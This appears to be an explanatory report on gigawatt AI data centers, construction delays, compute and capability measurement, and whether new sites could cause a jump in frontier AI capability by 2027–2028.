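# Gigawatt data centers, the chance of another large jump in AI capability, and the pressure to slow down for safety

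## What would count as a capability jump, and how is computing power measured?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million US homes according to *Trends in AI*, a page of running statistics from the research organization Epoch AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX own these sites or rent computing power in them, and more are under construction.

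With the new capacity, models could keep improving at the already fast pace of recent years, or one release could be far better than that trend would predict. The difference matters for safety because developers and governments can prepare for the next model by extrapolating from the last few. A model well above the trend may have abilities for which nobody has yet written tests or built safeguards.

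### What the chips do

An AI company divides its chips among four kinds of work. The first stage of making a model, and usually the largest, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, an automatic check or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model toward the attempts that scored well. Researchers also run experiments, training many smaller models to find out which methods work before committing to an expensive run. The fourth kind of work is inference, which means running a finished model for customers or the company's own staff.

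Developers used to spend about 100 times more computing on pretraining than on everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That began to change around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning models." These models work through a problem at length before answering, and heavier reinforcement learning makes them good at it.

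"Training compute" means the arithmetic in a model's final training run. "R and D compute" covers experiments as well as training, but not serving customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R and D compute in 2024. The final training run of GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, probably cost a few hundred million dollars. A company can therefore double its stock of chips without doubling its largest training run.

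The four uses also compete for the same chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have used about half of them for three months. He thought this "would be pretty irresponsible," since the company needed the chips for its customers and experiments.

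### Units of computing and power

The basic unit of computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers state training compute as a total number of FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size You was thinking of, would take a standard laptop 30 million years, according to Transformer.

A data center's capacity is a rate, usually measured in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database divides the combined peak speed of a site's chips by the peak speed of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 8-bit numbers common in training. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying the rate by time gives the total number of operations. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would take 58 days to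 perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Real runs take considerably longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Power is a third quantity, and companies often announce it instead of computing capacity. The figure may refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or to facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. In Epoch AI's breakdown of a typical site at peak load, the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as its IT equipment, the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the servers draw 1.53 times as much as the AI chips inside them. A one-gigawatt facility of this kind has about 710 megawatts of IT power, and only about 410 megawatts reach the chips. Companies like Google and Amazon run more efficient sites, for which Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 between facility and IT power, so the same gigawatt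 would give them about 830 megawatts of IT power.

These figures are also upper limits. Epoch AI reports that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Gigawatts also don't convert to H100-equivalents at a fixed rate. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so two sites with the same power, built two years apart, can differ a lot in what they can train.

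### Tracking capability

Capability is harder to measure than computing. The standard tests of AI models, known as benchmarks, wear out quickly: weak models all score near zero, strong ones all score near 100 percent, and a test can separate two models only while both are somewhere in the middle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got around this by joining many tests into one scale. Their method assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. Leaving aside points from lucky guesses, the expected score then follows an S-shaped curve:

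expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should get about half the marks. The slope sets how fast the score rises as capability increases beyond that point. No model has to take every test, because the models that took more than one test link the tests together. If models that took two tests scored lower on the second, the second is harder, and a good score on it counts for more.

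Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it builds from 41 benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary, because Epoch AI fixed the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the AECI relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with the public ECI scores.

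The main weakness of the ECI is that it shares the faults of the benchmarks it is built from. Developers can tune their models to do well on known tests, and few tests closely resemble a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

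The other common measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the time the professionals took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

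That two-hour figure refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 works alone. Agents that finish a task usually do so several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success also varies from task to task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. One of the measure's developers at METR (2026) wrote that time horizons were 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision.

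The time horizon no longer measures the best models reliably. METR (2026) noted in a review of its modelling choices that the suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can change the result a great deal. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The ECI is better for spotting a jump among models as strong as those of late 2026.

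### On-trend gains and jumps

The record score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models before them. Epoch AI found these rates by fitting a straight line through the record-setting models of each kind.

A capability jump is a release that scores clearly above the earlier trend, with its size stated as months ahead. Suppose a leading developer releases a model two months after its previous best. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the new model should score a little over 2 points higher. If it scored 8 points higher instead, it would be more than 5 points above the trend, or nearly five months ahead, and would count as a jump.

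Record models scatter around the trend line and their scores are uncertain, so a model has to be several points above the line to be clearly above it. For early December 2026, Epoch AI's line is at about 169, and its 90 percent prediction interval for a new record model runs from 165 to 175. The 8-point gain in the example would put a model close to the upper edge of that interval. A much smaller jump could be real, but one release would not be enough to distinguish it from ordinary scatter. Epoch AI also re-estimates all scores together as new results arrive. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 points in the data of September 1, 2026, and 162 in Lee's comparison in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so a one-point difference means very little.

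A capability jump has to be measured against the trend, not just against the previous model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 about two months later, nearly twice the gain expected over that time. But OpenAI was catching up to the trend, since GPT-5 Pro had scored about 2 points below it and GPT-5.2 Pro landed almost exactly on it.

AI can improve a great deal without departing from the trend. Two years at the current rate of 14 points a year would add 28 points, more than the 20 that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Someone who predicts that AI will be far more capable in 2028 is therefore not necessarily predicting a jump. The earlier increase from 6 points a year to 14 was not a jump in this sense either, because it was a change in the rate of progress over many releases. That speedup may also be limited to certain tasks. Reinforcement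 learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check.

An overall score can also hide a jump in a single field. In Lee's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points overall, but it performed like a 170-point model in mathematics and a 164-point model in software engineering. That 6-point gap equals about five months of general progress. Jumps in single fields may matter most for safety, because a model that improved sharply only at breaking into computer systems, for example, could do harm even if its overall score barely rose.

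### Why people connect scale with jumps

The idea that a much bigger computer produces a suddenly better model comes largely from OpenAI's GPT series. Up to GPT-4, each whole-numbered generation used around 100 times more training compute than the one before: about 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Each was plainly more capable than its predecessor. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

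People who expect gigawatt sites to bring another leap of this kind are assuming that the pattern will continue. The next hundredfold step would be the 10²⁷ FLOP run that OpenAI could not afford in early 2025. But GPT-5 broke the pattern, since it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and got its gains from reinforcement learning on a smaller model. The earlier steps were also less abrupt than they felt. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, which is how long OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 may have been a shock partly because few strong models appeared in between. Between September 2024 and June 2026, by contrast, 13 models set a new record on the ECI, about one every seven weeks.

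For gigawatt data centers to lead to a jump in capability, they first have to open with working chips. A developer then has to use a large share of those chips for one training run, leaving fewer for its experiments and customers. That run has to raise capability beyond the existing trend, which already includes the effects of years of rapid growth in computing power. Companies and governments have to decide how much risk to accept before they know whether any of this will happen.

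## How much data center capacity is being built, and when will it be ready?

At the end of November 2026, the five largest AI data centers were all in the United States, and each had roughly 0.8 million H100-equivalents or more. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that Colossus 2, one of the five, had 946 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By late November it had raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated history of the site, a third building should bring it to 1,531 megawatts and 1.8 million in February 2027. SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes coding tools, so no single developer may ever be able to use all of it.

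Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the second-largest by power, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power but only 818,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas gets just over a million from 824 megawatts, because its NVIDIA chips are more efficient than Amazon's. Newer chips will be even more efficient. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that another Texas site will have 3.6 million H100-equivalents on 1,400 megawatts, about twice as much computing per megawatt as Abilene.

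The 99 sites Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, a little over a quarter of it at the five largest. With cooling and other overhead, the sites could draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI knows of nothing of comparable size in China. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* put Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

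### Forecasts and deliveries

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when these same five sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. The table shows the outcomes a year later. They assume the lower ratio of facility power to IT power, 1.2, for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for the other owners.

| Site and users | H100-equivalents, late November 2026 | IT power | Forecast date for 1 GW of facility power | Outcome |
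|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | July 2026 | About November 2026 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 MW | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW so far |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft, OpenAI) | 769,000 | 636 MW | March 2026, "borderline" | About 0.8 GW so far |

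Three of the five sites reached a gigawatt, about two to four months late, and the other two still have not. The forecasts were somewhat too optimistic, but Epoch AI's forecast that Colossus 2 would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 was very accurate.

Part of the shortfall at Prometheus arose because Epoch AI had misjudged what was there. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an industry expert explained in April 2026 that several buildings it had counted were not for AI or did not hold the chips it had assumed. Epoch AI then cut its estimate of the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. In June it still expected Meta to reach that figure by October.

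Dates further in the future have slipped more. Epoch AI originally expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater Wisconsin, potentially the largest site, in September 2027, but its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now gives the second quarter of 2028.

Meta's Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, has slipped further. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on November 27, now projects 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million a year later. The main problem is power. Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, doesn't expect to finish the two gas plants next to the campus until the end of 2028, and a third plant nearby will follow in 2029. The buildings are further along. Satellite images from September show three of the nine complete, with their cooling almost installed, and most of the others well advanced.

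### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Companies rarely publish the exact capacity of a site, so Epoch AI works most of it out from the outside. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and building permits, then buy satellite images of them. The cooling equipment is the most useful thing in the pictures. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, and the machines that remove the heat usually stand on the roof or beside the building. The researchers identify the type of machine, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. Epoch AI then calculates:

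IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost identical to the figure in a permit document.

Epoch AI can estimate a site's power capacity more reliably if the company discloses its chips, by multiplying the number of chips by the server power needed per chip. SpaceX gave chip counts for Colossus 2 in the filing for its stock offering. Without disclosure, Epoch AI assumes a site has whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

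Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. For New Carlisle, the range is about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the ranking of the largest sites is uncertain. Misidentifying the equipment can cause bigger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Fairwater Wisconsin, an implausible figure for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, including those at New Carlisle, because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

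Dates are harder to estimate than size because a satellite image can show a finished roof but not whether the chips below it are running. Epoch AI normally assumes the chips start running 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. It used a similar rule to estimate that the last two buildings at New Carlisle would start running in October 2026.

Epoch AI's forecast for Abilene was too early. It expected four of the eight buildings to be running by April 1, 2026, but three weeks after that date, Oracle, which owns the chips, implied in a post that only two were. Epoch AI then moved its date for the next two buildings to late May. They were still not online in June, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects. The next firm evidence in Epoch AI's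 *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* is from September 10, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, but Oracle has given no date for them.

### The gap until late 2027

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The estimate is based on only ten record-setting observations, and some sites appear more than once. When Epoch AI varied the dates and capacities within their margins of error, it got growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

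Colossus 2 is almost exactly on this trend, which gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the end of November 2026 and about 5 million for the end of 2027. The known projects are unlikely to reach the 5 million by then. Epoch AI's research in June suggested that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expected the largest site's capacity to return to the trend around the start of 2028, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were each due to have at least about 3.5 million H100-equivalents.

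Epoch AI has since moved its expected date for Hyperion back by a year. It has also cut its figure for planned capacity at Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to under 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Google's Goodnight site was due to have 2.0 million in October 2027. Neither Goodnight nor Cedar Rapids would be much larger than Colossus 2, which is planned to have 1.8 million, so a much larger site may now not be ready until 2028. Shackelford could be ready sooner, but it had no power online in July 2026.

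Power capacity shows a similar pattern. In September, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had been doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3 times a year. Computing capacity has grown faster because chips have improved. The expansions at Colossus 2 and New Carlisle roughly keep up with the power trend into early 2027, but the three record-setting sites projected for 2028 have only about half the power that the trend predicts. When a trend is fitted to both past and projected records, growth slows to about 1.5 times a year after 2026. Epoch AI called this at most weak evidence of a slowdown, since it had only six past records and five projected ones, and construction plans often change. But one of the 2028 sites was Hyperion, projected to have 1,676 megawatts that January, and its new date makes the shortfall worse.

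So a new building is unlikely to cause a jump in AI capability before late 2027. The planned expansion of Colossus 2 adds only about a quarter to its current capacity. Until late 2027, a developer that wants many more chips for one training run will have to take them from other work or link several sites. Linking distant campuses is still uncommon, and Epoch AI knows of demonstrations only at a smaller scale. How large a run the existing sites allow is a separate question, because developers have barely had time to use them. Abilene probably reached its full size only in November, and a model trained on the whole site would take months to appear.

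### Single sites and the total supply of chips

Even the largest data center has only a small part of the world's AI computing capacity. New Carlisle, the largest in March 2026, had 686,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

The total has also grown more steadily. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy NVIDIA's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may just have been between chip generations. NVIDIA has begun shipping its next chip, Rubin, but had not recorded any sales of it by the end of July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips, known as TPUs, are growing quickly.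 Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, which is twice as much as in the second quarter and more than the whole of Colossus 2.

A developer's total capacity matters as much as its largest site, since experiments and customers' requests can run anywhere. Anthropic, for example, uses New Carlisle, both Colossus sites, Amazon's data centers in Mississippi and Lake Mariner. Capacity at Lake Mariner rose from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents at the end of October. Moving customers to the smaller sites would free chips at the larger ones for training. Developers can therefore get more computing even while the record for the largest single site is not rising. New supply is still growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, which means it doubles every nine months.

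### What slows construction

Electricity is the most common obstacle. Between 2022 and 2024, utilities received far more requests from data centers than they could handle. In Northern Virginia the time to connect a new data center rose from two years to as much as seven, Cleanview reported, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests.

Developers responded by building their own power plants, but the wait for a combined-cycle gas turbine, the efficient kind that utilities use, has grown to as much as seven years. The three main manufacturers, which lost money when demand for gas plants collapsed in the early 2000s, told customers they had no plans to expand production much. Crusoe, the company building Stargate Abilene, instead bought 29 smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines. Vantage, which is building Shackelford, ordered more than 670 piston engines to generate 2.58 gigawatts.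 Such equipment arrives sooner, but few companies have run it at this scale. During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling.

So far, building a private power plant has not clearly been faster than connecting to the grid. Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene in about 12 months, quicker than any project Cleanview had measured, but fell behind on the later ones. Amazon's New Carlisle site takes its power from the grid and passed a gigawatt months before Abilene. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Amazon had a grid connection that many newer projects can't get.

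Local opposition often concerns these power plants as well as the data centers. In April 2026 the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that runs Colossus 2, for operating gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis. State officials counted 46 turbines, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The NAACP then asked the court for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, and xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The order could therefore have stopped much of the computing at the largest site in the world.

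Other disputes have affected sites that aren't open yet. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline in March 2026 that would have supplied a 2.45-gigawatt Stargate project. In New Jersey, the developer of a data center for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for its engines. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's partner SoftBank is building, has banned future data centers, and residents oppose another Stargate site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. These disputes haven't stopped the overall build-out, but a company that needs one very large site has fewer places to build than one that can use ten small ones.

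Chip supply also limits how quickly data center capacity can grow. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, partly because the machines it needs take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years. Chipmakers would therefore have to meet a sudden rise in demand in 2027 mostly from factories they have already built or begun.

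### Do larger projects take longer?

Epoch AI listed these waiting times as part of an argument that the growth in computing would soon slow down. Nobody knows how profitable the next generation of models will be, so investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They are more likely to pay for perhaps ten times more computing, see what it earns, and then decide on the next step. And each step takes longer than the one before:

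| Investment in computing | What the company has to do | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of computing, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with the added delays. Epoch AI thought the true delay could be as little as four months per tenfold increase, because investors might learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product and companies can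 shorten the wait if they spend enough.

xAI's two Colossus sites allow a rough test of Epoch AI's estimate of how build time grows with capacity. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, and the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and it had 1.1 million by mid-June 2026, about 15 and a half months later. The second site had 11 times the capacity and took a little over 11 months longer to build, which is very close to the estimate. xAI started Colossus 2 about ten months after Colossus 1 but finished it 21 months after.

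This is one pair of projects by an unusually fast builder, and the other sites took longer. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Amazon began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, and the site reached a gigawatt 25 months later. Abilene took about 29 months. Two years is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for a gigawatt site, at the low end of Epoch AI's range of two to three years.

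The argument is weaker on how investors behave. Meta began clearing land for Hyperion in December 2024, ten months before the first chips were running at Prometheus. By February 2026, Amazon was preparing the ground for 14 more buildings at New Carlisle while still working on the first 18. Neither company waited to see what one project earned before starting the next. Because the projects overlap, new capacity keeps arriving while the larger sites are still under construction, which hides how long they take to build. This may be why the single-site record stayed on trend through 2026 even though each project took longer.

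Overlapping construction cannot offset the delay forever if construction times keep growing, and the schedules for 2027 and 2028 look more like what Epoch AI predicted. Hyperion will need about four years from the first land clearing to its first large block of computing, mostly because of the wait for gas plants. But Epoch AI's argument was about a developer's total computing capacity, and the evidence for a slowdown there is weaker because chip sales have grown at roughly the same rate since 2024.

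## How large a training run will the new sites allow?

A developer that trained one model on every chip at Colossus 2 for 100 days could use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 250 times the training compute of GPT-4. Nobody is likely to attempt this soon, because the three companies that share the site also need chips for other work. The same calculation with different inputs gives a rough size for the runs that developers might choose.

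### The arithmetic for one site

Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its speed on 8-bit ones. Allowing for idle time, a run gets perhaps 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives:

1,500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Meta's Hyperion, with the 2.8 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2028, could do nearly twice as much in the same time. The total changes a good deal with the assumptions:

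| Assumptions | Colossus 2, late 2026 | Hyperion, end of 2028 | Hyperion, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40 percent use, 100 days | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
| The same at 30 percent use | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| The same for 180 days | 9.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ |

Forty percent utilization may be too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. It assumes no more than 20 percent for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts at tasks uses the chips less efficiently. If half of a 100-day run on Colossus 2 were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the total would fall to about 3.2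 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers therefore get fewer operations from the same data center as they shift toward reinforcement learning.

The next table compares the basic Colossus 2 run with earlier models. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, which also rates how reliable they are.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Colossus 2 run compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time | 250 times |
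| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative, from earlier Claude models | 35 times |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and company statements | 11 times |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest run with a public Epoch AI estimate | 10 times |
| Claude Mythos generation | 1 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Outside guesses | 4 to 5 times |

Developers now publish so little about training compute that researchers sometimes estimate it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose training compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is probably too low, because it is only about three times the figure for GPT-4, and Epoch AI elsewhere groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model.

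Even a training run on all of Colossus 2 would not exceed the trend in training compute. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, with a range of four- to sixfold in Epoch AI's estimate. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, would lead to a run of about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in July 2027. A developer that started training on all of Colossus 2 in December 2026 would probably release the model around the middle of 2027, after 5 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP of training, which is somewhat less than the trend predicts.

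### Other uses for the chips

Serving customers uses a large part of every developer's computing. OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leaned more toward research, spending about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. According to its prospectus, its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of it for serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

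Most R&D compute doesn't go into final training runs either. Denain and Wu had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its 2024 R&D compute budget on the final runs of models it released. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, they looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Both had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP in each final run and convert it to dollars. Final runs took about 23 percent of the budget at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai.

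The rest pays for experiments, for generating training data and for models that the company never releases. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does.

A final run that uses 10 percent of a company's yearly R and D compute in 100 days occupies about 36 percent of its R and D chips while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 60 percent of them were for R and D, in line with its spending, such a run would have used 260,000 of them and reached about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to the outside guesses for the Mythos generation, but those guesses are also based on estimates of a company's total capacity, so they don't independently confirm it.

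On these assumptions, the run would have used about 22 percent of Anthropic's chips. By using half of them, the company could have made its largest run more than twice as big without waiting for a new building. Putting a larger share of existing chips into one run would be expensive, but it is the most direct way for a developer to get ahead of the trend in training compute.

Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If less than a third of that spending went to serving customers, as it did over the half-year, each dollar spent serving them brought in more than $6. Anthropic would therefore lose far more revenue by taking chips away from customers than it pays to rent those chips.

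Renting all of Colossus 2 for 100 days would cost $5.4 billion to $7.2 billion at $1.50 to $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a rate toward the low end of what Denain and Wu assumed. That is roughly 55 to 75 percent of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Taking chips from experiments could also limit what a company learns. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (December 2025). A company that doesn't yet know which training methods work best may learn more from dozens of these runs than from one giant run. AI agents also need chips for research they do largely by themselves, which took about 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic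 Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### How long leading developers can outgrow the chip supply

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The largest run therefore doubles every year relative to the supply of new chips. Developers have managed this partly by training for longer and partly by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips, and neither can go on indefinitely.

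Frontier AI developers still have some room to increase their share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how long chips take to start running after a chipmaker records the sale. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. If it is six months, only about 12 million were. Epoch AI later estimated that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab had another 2.6 million between them, which brings the five developers' share to between 38 and 51 percent. Much of the remainder serves other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

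How quickly the leaders could use up this room follows from a short formula:

years = ln(future share / present share) / ln(developers' yearly growth / world's yearly growth)

Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's capacity at 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. In its example, their capacity grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold. If they started with 20 percent, they would have half of the world's capacity after a little over three years and about 80 percent within five.

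The world total has since grown somewhat more slowly, 2.6-fold in the latest year. If the two companies' capacity still quadruples each year and the total grows 2.5-fold, they will have half of the total in about two years and 80 percent in three. If their capacity grew fivefold a year, to match the trend in training compute, they would reach 80 percent by the end of 2027. The other leading developers want more chips too, so the limit could arrive sooner.

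OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing about as fast as these examples require. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold over those two years, more than its electrical power did, because its chips also improved. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

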